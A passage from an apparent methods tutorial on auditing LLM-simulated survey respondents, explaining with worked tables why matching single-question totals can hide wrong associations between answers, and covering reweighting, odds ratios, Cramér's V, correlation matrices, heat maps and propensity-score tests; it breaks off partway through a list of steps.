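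The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of simulation methods. Researchers at Prolific, an online survey platform, surveyed 996 Americans and then simulated them in several ways. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating people one by one from demographic profiles roughly tripled the error in the distributions, compared with asking the model for the overall percentages. Yet the method with the worst distributions was among the best at identifying the most popular answer. This can happen when almost every simulated person gives the most common answer. If real opinion divides 45, 35 and 20 percent, the simulation might divide 90, 10 and 0, which identifies the most popular answer but gets the percentages wrong. Smith's (2026) Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, likewise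 describes synthetic respondents who make some opinions look nearly universal.

### Categories that never occur

When spread narrows, the options at the ends of a scale can nearly vanish. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found that narrowing and a shifted average did not fully explain this. The study fitted a statistical model to human answers on a rating scale and generated artificial answers from it. The lowest category received 21% of the artificial answers with the human average and spread, but 1.8% with the language model's. The language model actually used that category for only 0.18% of answers, a tenth of what its average and spread would imply.

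In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) worked with health records and found that a completely missing category causes problems later. Population synthesis combines survey records with census totals to build an artificial population for each small area, which researchers can use, for example, to simulate an epidemic. The survey supplies the combinations of characteristics, so errors in those combinations can carry over into the population. Anderson and colleagues replaced the survey records with records generated by two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

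The real survey was the 2023 Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large US health survey. Each model wrote as many records as the survey had for each state, 6,220 for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi, in batches of 75. Each record had 14 answers, covering demographics, insurance, illness and habits. The prompts asked for realistic marginal and joint distributions but contained no example records or target percentages, which is what "zero-shot" means here.

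The averages looked good, with a mean Jensen–Shannon divergence over the 14 questions of between 0.022 and 0.046 for the four files. Sex was almost perfect, and age and exercise scored about 0.01. Health insurance was the worst at 0.129, because both models generated far too few uninsured people. GPT-4.1 generated none, although its Colorado file had the best average of the four. An average over many questions can hide such a gap. If 8% of adults have no insurance, leaving them all out adds 0.04 to the divergence for the insurance question but only 0.003 to the average over 14 questions.

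The researchers then fitted the records to census totals for each neighbourhood, using iterative proportional fitting (IPF), which survey statisticians also call raking. IPF gives every record a weight and adjusts the weights until the age totals are right. It then does the same for sex, income and so on, and repeats the cycle until all the totals match. The procedure brought the four files closer together, with average divergences of 0.020 to 0.026, compared with 0.007 for populations built from the real survey. But divergence rose for some answers, such as body mass index in GPT-4.1's Mississippi file, where it went from 0.008 to 0.048.

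IPF could not add uninsured people to files that had none, because it only changes the weights of existing records. Gemini's files contained some uninsured people, but the insured share in its Colorado neighbourhoods correlated at only 0.22 with official estimates, compared with 0.59 for the population built from real records. The approach worked much better for general health, where the correlations for both models were above 0.7 in both states. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the records may be useful as a supplement but cannot yet replace a survey.

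A nearly empty category is not much better than a missing one. Suppose a file of 1,000 simulated records has two uninsured people where there should be 80. Reweighting can correct the total by giving those two a weight of 40 each, but all the file's information about the uninsured still comes from two simulated people. The effective sample size for the whole file is then only 247, using a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. An auditor should therefore list every answer option that real people use, with the number of unweighted simulated records that contain it.

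### A file with perfect totals

Now suppose a simulated file has none of these faults. In the following example, 1,000 real people and 1,000 simulated respondents answer two yes/no questions, A and B.

| | Real people | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A, yes to B | 400 | 480 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 200 | 120 |
| No to A, yes to B | 100 | 20 |
| No to A, no to B | 300 | 380 |
| **All who said yes to A** | 600 | 600 |
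| **All who said yes to B** | 500 | 500 |

In both the real and the simulated sample, 60% say yes to A and 50% say yes to B. On each question the ROC is 1, the total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are zero, and the ratio of standard deviations is 1. A second sample of real people would normally score worse. Yet people who say no to A and yes to B make up 10% of the real sample and only 2% of the simulated one, so anyone using the simulated sample to study that group would greatly underestimate its size.

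Measuring single questions more carefully would not help, since even independent draws pass such tests. The example is plausible, since *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that simulated publics reproduce the correlations between questions poorly.

### What the totals do rule out

Correct totals constrain the combinations a little. With 600 yes answers to A and 500 to B from 1,000 people, at most 500 people can have said yes to both. At least 100 must have, because there are 1,100 yes answers and only 1,000 people. The overlap can therefore be anything from 10% to 50% of the sample.

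These limits are called Fréchet bounds. If the two shares are *p* and *q*, the overlap is at least *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. Once the overlap is known, the totals determine the rest of the table. With an overlap of 400, 200 people must say yes only to A, 100 only to B, and 300 to neither. The overlap can be any whole number from 100 to 500, so there are 401 possible tables, and all of them get perfect single-question scores. Among the people who say no to A, the number who say yes to B ranges from all of them, when the overlap is 100, to none, when it is 500.

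Question totals from real surveys leave just as wide a range of possible overlaps between answers. Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option, on questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Given the real shares of people with credit-card debt and with a car loan, the share with both could have been anywhere from 0 to 40.6%, and it was actually 28.0%. In Jev's simulated population it was 16.1%, which is far too low but well inside those bounds, so checking against the real totals alone could not have revealed the error. Someone with separate tables linking each debt to investment ownership could estimate the share by assuming that the two debts are unrelated among people with the same investment status, but this gives 21.2%, which is also too low.

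Totals for subgroups narrow the range. Suppose half of the 1,000 people are under 50, and that 90% of them say yes to A and 80% to B, compared with 30% and 20% of the older people. The overall totals are still 60% and 50%. The number who say yes to both must be between 350 and 400 among the younger 500, and between 0 and 100 among the older 500. The range for the whole population is therefore 350 to 500 instead of 100 to 500, but the real 400 and the simulated 480 both still fit.

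Subgroup totals are also worth checking for their own sake. When Wu and Xiao asked Jev what share of the whole population sees men and women as similar in workplace abilities, it gave 61.3%, close to the real 63.3%. For women who described themselves as having traditional values, it gave 19.7%, far below the real 62.4%.

With more questions, the totals settle even less. Twenty yes/no questions have 20 totals and 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers.

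### Why reweighting leaves the fault in place

Someone who finds wrong totals in a simulated file may reweight it to match published ones. The odds ratio can help show what this does to the combinations, because it measures association in a way that does not depend on the totals. In the real sample, 400 of the people who say yes to A also say yes to B and 200 say no, which is odds of 2 to 1. Among people who say no to A, 100 say yes to B and 300 say no, which is odds of 1 to 3. Dividing 2 by one third gives an odds ratio of 6, where 1 would mean that the answers are unrelated. The odds ratio for the simulated respondents is 76.

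Suppose now that the simulated file began with the wrong totals, and that its maker reweighted it.

| | Before reweighting | Weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to A, yes to B | 640 | 0.75 | 480 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 160 | 0.75 | 120 |
| No to A, yes to B | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| No to A, no to B | 190 | 2 | 380 |
| **All who said yes to A** | 800 | | 600 |
| **All who said yes to B** | 650 | | 500 |
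| **Odds ratio** | 76 | | 76 |

Before reweighting, the shares were off by 20 points on A and 15 on B, and any single-question test would have detected the errors. Afterwards, both totals are exact. Correcting A happens to correct B here, but IPF normally has to alternate between them. The odds ratio is yes/yes times no/no, divided by the product of yes/no and no/yes. It is 76 in both columns because the weights of 0.75 and 2 each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel.

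Huang, Li and Shao (2026) prove in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* that, for any number of questions, reweighting to single-question totals preserves the odds ratio between two answers among people who gave identical answers to all the other questions. The result assumes that the file contains all the relevant combinations of answers and that the totals are attainable. In practice, missing combinations or capped weights may prevent an exact match. With more than two questions, the odds ratio across the whole file can also change, because reweighting alters the mix of people.

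Correlations depend on the totals, but correcting the totals by reweighting can make the correlations less accurate. In the example, the correlation between A and B is 0.41 among real people. In the simulated data, it is 0.63 before reweighting and 0.73 after.

Reweighting can still help. Huang and colleagues also prove that if a file has the right associations and only its single-question tendencies are off, reweighting to the true totals recovers the real joint distribution exactly. Song and Hong had a case close to this. Reweighting the Korean profiles to the April 2026 totals for sex, age and province reduced the total variation over all combinations from 1.81 to 0.73 points, so most of the error had been in the totals. But the corrected totals are not evidence that the simulation works, because reweighting forces them to match. An auditor should ask for the unweighted file and score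 both versions.

### Splitting the error in two

Huang and colleagues show how to divide a simulated file's error between its totals and its associations. They measure the error as the KL divergence from the real joint distribution of answers to the simulated one. If the "repaired" file is the simulated file reweighted to match the true totals, the following holds exactly.

KL(real, simulated) = KL(real, repaired) + KL(repaired, simulated)

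KL(real, repaired) is the dependence part, the error that remains when every total is right. KL(repaired, simulated) is the marginal part, which reweighting removes. For the file in the last table, the divergence before reweighting is 0.323, using base-2 logarithms. The dependence part is 0.172 and the marginal part is 0.151, so correcting every total removes a little less than half of the error.

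An auditor with only published totals can still calculate the marginal part, because the repaired file is built from the simulated records and the true totals. The dependence part requires real answers to both questions from the same people, so a full audit needs a person-level reference survey.

The split has two limits. If the simulated file lacks a combination of answers that real people give, the divergence is infinite, as it would be for GPT-4.1's health records, which include no uninsured people. Reweighting never increases this divergence when the totals are exact, but inaccurate totals leave some marginal error and can make the result worse than the original file.

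The dependence part can be arbitrarily large while the marginal part is zero. In a two-question example from Huang and colleagues, half of the real people say yes to both questions and half say no to both, while every simulated respondent gives one yes and one no. All the totals are 50%, but the real and simulated files share no combination of answers, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their joint distributions is at its maximum. The reverse cannot happen, because the distributions for each single question are always at least as close as the joint distributions.

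### Training a model one question at a time

Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters using models trained on real survey answers. They used 21 questions on personal values from the European Social Survey (ESS) and 12 questions from TALIS, an international survey of teachers, on teachers' confidence in their abilities. The hardest test used countries and groups of questions that the models had not seen in training.

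They compared four ways of simulating respondents, each with two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The zero-shot version was not trained on survey answers. The single-question version learned to predict each answer from a person's background, without access to the other answers. The sequential version worked through the questionnaire in a fixed order, with access to the earlier answers.

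The fourth method, FR-LLM, is the researchers' own. It trains one model on single questions to learn the totals, and another on complete questionnaires in random order to learn which answers go together. The questionnaire model generates 16 candidate questionnaires for each person. FR-LLM then reweights these questionnaires until their totals match the single-question model's predictions. Reweighting doesn't change any individual answer, so it preserves the associations within each questionnaire.

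One of the outcomes was Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the questions in a scale. It compares the variance of people's total scores with the sum of the variances of the separate questions. If the answers are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one question also score high on the others, the total varies more, and alpha approaches 1. In the example with A and B, alpha is 0.58 for the real people and 0.85 for the simulated ones.

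The table gives the results for Qwen on the hardest test. Lower is better throughout.

| | ESS, error on single questions | ESS, error in alpha | TALIS, error on single questions | TALIS, error in alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.078 | 0.470 | 0.078 | 0.796 |
| Single-question training | 0.038 | 0.378 | 0.018 | 0.776 |
| Sequential training | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.095 |
| FR-LLM | 0.038 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

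The error on single questions is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence. Single-question training ties for the lowest such error on both surveys, but its error in alpha is very large. On TALIS, where the figure comes from a single scale, the error in alpha is 0.776. Since alpha cannot exceed 1, the simulated alpha was probably below 0.23, which means the simulated teachers' answers to related questions were only weakly related to each other. The A and B example has the opposite fault, because its answers are too closely related.

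The pattern held across all 12 combinations of survey, test and model. Single-question training and FR-LLM had identical errors on single questions to three decimal places, as expected, since one method takes its totals from the other. But errors in alpha ranged from 0.363 to 0.833 for single-question training and from 0.001 to 0.078 for FR-LLM. Sequential training did worse than single-question training on single questions in 11 of the 12 combinations. An auditor who looked only at single questions would therefore nearly always have rejected it, although its errors in alpha never exceeded 0.130.

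For the ESS test with new questions but familiar countries, Huang and colleagues set a floor for the error by repeatedly drawing two samples of real respondents and comparing them. The samples differed by 0.007 both on single questions and in alpha. With Qwen, single-question training had about three times that error on single questions but about fifty times that error in alpha. FR-LLM's error in alpha was still eleven times the floor, so it did not match a second sample of real people either.

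These results come from models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters, trained on real answers to fixed-choice questions, so they do not show how well a larger model would do from a prompt alone. They suggest that complete questionnaires are valuable even in modest numbers. When the researchers trained Qwen on only 1,000 ESS respondents, single-question training and FR-LLM both had an error of 0.054 on single questions, but the error in alpha was 0.406 for single-question training and 0.066 for FR-LLM.

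## Pairs of answers and correlation matrices

A cross-tabulation of two questions is the smallest table that can show whether the right answers occur together in the same people. A questionnaire with 20 questions gives 190 such tables, so an auditor needs a score for each table and a way to read all the scores together.

### Scoring one table

The simulated file exactly matches the real totals for questions A and B from the previous section, but its odds ratio is 76, compared with 6 among real people. The real counts, from yes/yes to no/no, are 400, 200, 100 and 300, and the simulated ones are 480, 120, 20 and 380. The ratios for the four cells are 0.83, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.79, so the two-way ROC is 0.61, although the ROC for each question alone is 1. Two samples of 1,000 real people would typically score about 0.93 on the two-way table.

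To calculate the pMSE of a table, the auditor mixes the two files and finds each record's propensity score, the estimated probability that the record is artificial. In a table, this is simply the artificial share of the cell. It is 480 out of 880, or 0.55, for people who say yes to both questions, and 20 out of 120, or 0.17, for those who say no to A and yes to B. If the two files matched, every score would be 0.5. The pMSE is the average squared distance from 0.5 over all the records. For files of equal size, Raab gives the formula as

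pMSE = Σ (*s* + *y*) × (*s*/(*s* + *y*) − 0.5)² / *N*

where *s* and *y* are the simulated and real counts in a cell and *N* is the number of records in both files together. Here the result is 0.0113.

To interpret that number, Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021), in *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*, divide it by the value expected from a correct synthesis model. For two files of equal size and a table with *k* cells, the expected value is (*k* − 1)/8*N*, which is 0.00019 here, so the ratio is 60. They aim for ratios below 10, and preferably below 3. *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data* (2022) treats data with ratios under 30 as generally usable.

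These limits come from experience with agencies' files, and the human floor is a safer pass mark for simulated respondents. The expected ratio of 1 assumes a generator fitted to the reference records, whereas a second independent sample of real people would average about 2. The ratio also grows with the number of records. With the same percentages, it would be 6 for files of 100 people each, which passes, and 600 for files of 10,000 each.

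Cramér's V compares the counts in a table with those expected if the answers were unrelated. The auditor calculates it separately for the real and simulated files, then takes the difference. For two yes/no questions, V equals the absolute value of phi, the ordinary correlation between answers coded as 1 and 0, so it is 0.41 in the real file and 0.73 in the simulated file. The difference is 0.33 when calculated from the unrounded values.

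The next table applies these measures, together with total variation, to the simulated file and to two of the baselines.

| Compared with the 1,000 real people | Simulated file | Independent draws | Second sample of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way ROC | 0.61 | 0.65 | about 0.93 |
| Total variation | 16% | 20% | about 3% |
| pMSE ratio | 60 | 58 | about 2 |
| Difference in Cramér's V | +0.33 | −0.41 | about 0.03 either way |

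ROC ranks the independent draws above the simulated file because it counts every cell equally, and the smallest cell is almost empty in the simulated file. Total variation gives the opposite ranking, and the pMSE ratios are nearly equal. Only the difference in Cramér's V shows that the two files have opposite faults, so an auditor needs it, or a correlation, alongside one of the other three measures.

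The choice among the other measures often matters less. Raab and colleagues scored the 120 three-way tables of one synthetic file with several measures, nearly all of which correlated above 0.9 with each other. The pMSE and Jensen–Shannon divergence correlated above 0.99. The comparison did not include ROC.

### Comparing whole matrices

A correlation matrix is a grid with every question along both sides and the correlation between each pair in the cells. To compare two matrices, an auditor lists the correlations above the diagonal of each, in the same order. The correlation between the two lists shows whether the same pairs of questions are strongly related in both files. The root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the lists, shows how far the correlations differ in size.

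Suppose a third question, C, joins A and B, and three artificial files have the following correlations.

| | A and B | A and C | B and C | Pattern | RMSE | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | | |
| Doubled file | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.26 | +0.23 |
| Rearranged file | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.76 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Independent draws | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.26 | −0.23 |

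The doubled file reproduces the pattern of associations perfectly, although every association is twice as strong as it should be. The rearranged file has the smallest RMSE but makes B and C the most closely related pair, when they are really the least. RMSE also does not distinguish the doubled file from independent draws. The average signed difference does, but it is zero for the rearranged file because the errors cancel. An auditor should therefore report how well the pattern matches, the RMSE and the average signed difference.

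For answers without a natural order, the matrix can hold Cramér's V instead of correlations. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for musical taste in *Tastes without distinction*, using the 2012 Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, in which 9,249 Americans said whether they liked each of 17 genres. Three models from early 2025 received each person's demographic profile and answered all 17 questions in a single call. The researchers compared Cramér's V between the simulated and real answers for all 136 pairs of genres, with bootstrap samples of the real survey as a benchmark. The simulated people liked too many genres, and the relations between their tastes were badly distorted, so asking all the questions in a single call does not guarantee realistic associations. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also found that four families of open models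 agreed well with international survey answers on average but had different patterns of correlation.

### Fine-tuning and persona prompting on the World Values Survey

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) used pattern and RMSE to compare two ways of making a small language model, phi-3, answer as a member of a group. Persona prompting names the group in the prompt. Demographic fine-tuning produced OpinionGPT, a version of phi-3 with a separate add-on for each group, trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions.

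The reference was the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious values. For each of ten groups, both methods generated 500 separate answers to each of 193 questions. The groups were men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East.

On single questions, fine-tuning produced answers closer to the real distributions for eight of the ten groups than persona prompting did. Persona prompting greatly reduced the variety of answers, sometimes to a single option, while fine-tuning often produced too much variety.

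For the correlations, Williams and colleagues left out 18 questions whose answers have no natural order, leaving 175 questions and 15,225 pairs. They also grouped the questions into 12 topics and repeated the comparison. For a lower benchmark, they shuffled each question's real group averages among the groups, which destroys the associations. For an upper benchmark, they compared two random halves of the real sample.

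| | Pattern, questions | RMSE, questions | Pattern, topics | RMSE, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled real averages | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the real sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Persona prompting does better than fine-tuning on pattern, reversing the ranking. Fine-tuning still has a slightly better RMSE for questions, but not for topics. Williams and colleagues suggest that the separate add-ons may diverge from one another, while persona prompting uses one model for every group. Both methods did poorly, which matters more than the difference between them. A pattern score of 0.158 means that the simulated correlations account for only about 2.5% of the variation in the real ones.

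Williams and colleagues averaged the answers within each group and calculated each correlation from ten group averages, not from the answers of individuals. The models generated every answer separately, so no simulated person had a full set of answers to correlate. The groups overlap, since one person can be German, female and liberal.

Correlations between group averages can be very different from correlations between people. Suppose the share who say yes to A rises in steps of two points from 40% in the first group to 58% in the tenth, the shares for B are the same, and the two answers are unrelated within every group. The ten pairs of averages correlate perfectly, but the correlation across individuals is only 0.01. The real averages in this study seem to be strongly correlated. The RMSE of 0.849 for the shuffled averages implies that the typical correlation between two questions is close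 to 0.8, positive or negative, which is far stronger than usual for two attitudes measured across individuals.

The study is therefore good evidence that these two methods fail to reproduce how opinions vary together across large groups. It doesn't show whether either method could produce realistic individuals. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest generating each answer by giving the model the earlier ones, which would produce complete respondents.

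### How a profile creates associations

Two answers can be associated because people with different profiles answer both questions differently, or because of differences among people who share a profile. The law of total covariance separates these two sources:

Cov(A, B) = average of Cov(A, B) within profiles + Cov(profile averages of A, profile averages of B)

Covariance measures how much two answers vary together, before it is scaled to give a correlation. For two yes/no questions, it is the share of people who say yes to both minus the product of the shares who say yes to each. Among the real people in the example, it is 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.10. In the simulated file, it is 0.18.

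Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, point out that generating each answer independently from a profile sets the covariance between answers within that profile to zero, even if every answer has the right distribution for the profile. Suppose half the people in the example have a degree, and the profile records only whether a person has one. The next table shows three files that a model might generate with a separate call for each question. Each file has the correct totals of 60% and 50%.

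| | Graduates who say yes to A, to B | Others who say yes to A, to B | Covariance between profiles | Covariance within profiles | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70%, 60% | 50%, 40% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Correct shares | 70%, 60% | 50%, 40% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Heavily exaggerated shares | 100%, 95% | 20%, 5% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Errors that cancel | 85%, 90% | 35%, 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.41 |

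With the correct shares for graduates and for others, the association almost disappears, because most of it comes from differences among people with the same education. If the model overstates how much the answers depend on education, the association becomes too strong. The heavily exaggerated shares reproduce every cell of the simulated file in the running example. That file's odds ratio of 76 could therefore come from a model that only exaggerates the difference between graduates and everyone else, without linking the two answers directly.

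In the last row, the exaggeration exactly offsets the missing association within profiles. The simulated two-way table matches the real one, so no measure in this section would detect the fault. To find it, an auditor has to repeat the comparison within each profile group. The two answers correlate at 0.40 among real graduates and 0.37 among the others, but both correlations are zero in the simulation. When a profile has too many fields for this, the auditor can regress each answer on the profile and correlate the residuals. Asking the whole questionnaire in a single call allows associations within a profile, but Hou and Wang note that the answers may then depend on question order and prompt length.

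Both faults occur in practice. The models that Huang and colleagues trained on single questions produced too little association between answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) also used a separate call for every question but found too much association.

Suchecki and Florès used data on 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave 31 facts about each person to two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Of these facts, 21 were personal values, such as how much the person cares about following rules. The models then answered 15 questions on trust, politics, immigration, climate and other subjects, and Suchecki and Florès compared their answers with the same person's real ones.

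| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that the profile predicts | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation that the profile does not predict | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The first two rows use the total variation in the real answers as the unit. The profile explained two to three times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones, and left much less unexplained. Asking GPT-5-mini the same questions again with the same profile restored little of the missing variation, because the random variation between calls was only 12% of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained in real people's answers.

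The effective number of dimensions measures how many independent patterns the 15 answers contain. It would be 15 if no two answers were correlated and 1 if all moved together. For *m* questions it equals *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*²), where *r*² is the average squared correlation over all pairs. The three values correspond to typical correlations of about 0.20 for real people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. Since no call contained an earlier answer, the profile must have created the associations in the models' answers. Real people's answers were less closely related, even though both their personal characteristics and their earlier answers could link them.

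### Answers that follow one dimension

In political science, constraint is the extent to which a person's position on one issue predicts their positions on others. Barrie and Cerina (2026) measured it for 28 language models in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey and profiles with demographic traits.

They used polychoric correlations, which suit ordered answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Like the Gaussian copula in the voting example, the method assumes each answer reflects a hidden, normally distributed score and estimates the correlation between those scores. For questions A and B, the polychoric correlation is about 0.61 among the real people and 0.94 in the simulated file, compared with ordinary correlations of 0.41 and 0.73. Ordinary correlations tend to be lower because answers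 with only a few options record the hidden scores roughly.

Barrie and Cerina then found the first principal component, the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation. Its share of the total variance is high when one underlying attitude, such as being left-wing or right-wing, governs most answers. If every pair of the 52 questions correlated at 0.1, the first component would account for 12% of the variance, and if every pair correlated at 0.3, 31%. They also used a measure based on the determinant of the correlation matrix, a number that is 1 when no answers are correlated and falls to 0 when one answer can be predicted exactly from the others.

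Across the models, simulated respondents showed substantially more constraint than real people. Controlling for demographic traits reduced constraint far more for the models than for people, which suggests that the profiles created much of the excess. The simulated answers also overemphasized the main dimension in the real data and lacked some of the weaker ones. This would mislead researchers looking for people with unusual combinations of views, such as social conservatives who favour redistribution. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites a similar result for simulated philosophers, whose answers correlated too strongly across questions.

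The Lithuanian employee survey shows the same fault on psychological scales. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the full matrix of correlations between the 68 items. The best language model scored 0.81 and the median model 0.74, while the Gaussian copula fitted to all the employees scored 0.95. The models treated a profile as generally positive or negative and answered almost every item accordingly, so subscales that are distinct in real people merged into one.

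A realistic level of correlation does not rule this out. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) examined decision models, which return a probability for each answer option, and found that most had correlations about as strong as those in human data. But these correlations mostly followed one general direction. In real people, two items from the same subscale correlate more strongly than two from different subscales, by 0.16 on average. An auditor can check this difference without comparing every pair.

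### Pairs of profile and answer

The association between a profile field and an answer can be wrong even though only the answer is generated. Suchecki and Florès found some of the largest errors where a profile field closely resembled a question. One question was whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. For GPT-5-mini, the profile field about following rules alone produced variation equal to 82% of the total variation in the real answers. Among real people, all 31 fields together accounted for only 23% of that variation.

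The pattern was similar for personal responsibility for reducing climate change. Caring about nature accounted for 62% of what the profile predicted in GPT-5-mini's answers and 54% in Gemini's, but only 25% in real people's answers. For real people, the best predictor was country of residence, which has no obvious connection to the wording of the question. Before running a simulation, an auditor could therefore list the pairs with similar wording and expect their simulated correlations to be too high. Removing the strongest fields is only a partial remedy. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential fields for each question, the variation that the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers fell by about half, and the model relied more on some of the remaining fields.

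The error can also go the other way. Interest in politics varied less with the profile among simulated respondents than among real ones, because most simulated respondents gave the same answer. "Quite interested" made up 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, but only 33% of real people chose it.

The direction of an association can also be wrong. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) used a 2022 European survey in which younger adults reported more loneliness than older ones, contrary to a common stereotype. The loneliness score adds up the answers to three questions and runs from 3 to 9. Each model received only a country, an age group and the date, and answered each of three versions of the prompt 50 times. The table gives the average score of people aged 65 or over minus that of people aged 18 to 34.

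| | Real people | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | +0.93 | −0.23 | −0.93 |
| Italy | −0.89 | +1.23 | +0.65 | −0.86 |
| Poland | −1.10 | +1.37 | +0.39 | −0.63 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | +0.03 | −0.47 | −0.74 |

Mistral reversed the gap in France, Italy and Poland with all three prompts, and Terra did so in Italy and Poland. Both models overestimated loneliness among older people. Cramér's V is unsuitable for a pair like this because it is never negative, so a reversed gap of the right size can get a perfect score. A signed correlation or a difference in averages shows the reversal.

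DeepSeek came within 0.07 points of the real gap between the age groups in France and 0.03 in Italy, but it underestimated loneliness in both groups. In France, its averages were 0.71 points too low for younger people and 0.66 too low for older people, so the errors almost cancelled out in the gap. Its results for older people are also less reliable, because with one version of the prompt only 41 to 44 of the 50 answers were valid. An auditor should report the average for each group as well as the difference between them.

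Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the distribution of scores for a whole age group. Terra's estimate of the gap was then within 0.04 points of the real one in both France and Italy. Terra could apparently estimate the gap at the group level but did not reproduce it when answering as individuals.

A model can reproduce the associations between profiles and answers without reproducing those between answers. Huang and colleagues changed one or two fields of a profile, such as education from low to high, and kept the rest fixed. They then compared the resulting change in the average answers with the real difference between the groups. Averaged over five such changes, the error was 0.262 points on the answer scale for the untrained model, 0.169 after training on single questions, and 0.164 for FR-LLM, their method, which also trains on complete questionnaires. Single-question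 training did almost as well as FR-LLM on this test, although it had failed badly on Cronbach's alpha. An auditor should therefore score the associations between profiles and answers separately from those between answers.

### Finding the worst pairs on a heat map

An average over 190 tables can hide a few very bad ones. A heat map shows them by listing the variables along both sides of a grid and colouring each cell by the score for its pair of variables. Raab and colleagues built these heat maps into their synthpop software and demonstrated them on ten variables from a survey.

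The median pMSE ratio over the 45 pairs was 1.95, which is very good, but the map showed a dark stripe for body weight. The four worst pairs all included weight, with ratios of 31 for sex, 18 for smoking, 16 for education, and 15 for height. The synthetic file had too many missing values for weight, which gave a ratio of 53 on weight alone. This error, rather than a faulty association, affected every table that included weight.

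Generating weight earlier in the sequence lowered its ratio to 0.3. The worst remaining pairs involved age, and some had ratios above 10. Generating records separately for people above and below 55 brought every pair below 7. Decision trees with the original order would have kept every pair below 3 without any adjustment. An auditor of simulated respondents can read the map in the same way but would adjust other things, such as the number of calls or the profile fields.

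The following ratios are invented to show what an auditor might find in a simulated file.

| | Age | Vote | Trust in others | Concern about climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote** | 2 | | | |
| **Trust in others** | 3 | 2 | | |
| **Concern about climate** | 2 | 41 | 3 | |
| **Smoking** | 24 | 22 | 26 | 23 |

Smoking scores badly when paired with any other question, so the auditor should first check its single-question totals. Vote and concern about climate score well with the remaining questions but badly with each other, which suggests that the problem is the association between them. A second map, showing the simulated correlation minus the real one in each cell, would show whether the model has made that association too strong or too weak. In a map with more questions, a dark block covering several questions on one subject might mean that the model has merged different attitudes into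 one.

The profile fields should sit together at one end of the grid, with the cells between them left blank because the researcher supplied those values. The remaining cells form two regions, one for pairs of profile field and answer and one for pairs of answers, and a fault may appear in only one of them. For instance, if a model answers each question separately and uses the profile well, the associations between profile and answers may look fine while many of those between answers are too weak.

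Some pairs will fail by chance. If the pass mark for each pair is a score that 95% of real samples reach, about 10 of 190 pairs will fail even when the file contains only real people. The auditor can redraw the map with a second set of simulated answers and a different split of the real sample, then investigate the pairs that fail both times.

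## Can a classifier tell simulated respondents from real ones? The propensity score test

A simulated file can have small faults in many pairs of answers without clearly failing on any one pair. A classifier tests all the answers at once. It is a statistical model that predicts whether a record comes from a real person or a simulated respondent. If the two files have the same joint distribution, its predictions for new records will be no better than guesses.

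For a single table, the propensity score is the share of respondents in each cell who are artificial. That doesn't work for 20 questions, because most combinations of answers occur once or never. A classifier can estimate the scores instead.

### From two files to one score

The calculation has six steps.

1. Stack the real and simulated files, using the same columns and the same codes for missing answers.
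2. Add a label to each row, 0 for a real person and 1 for a simulated respondent.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the answers.
4. Record each row's propensity score.
5. Calculate the pMSE, the average squared distance of the scores from the simulated share of the stacked file.
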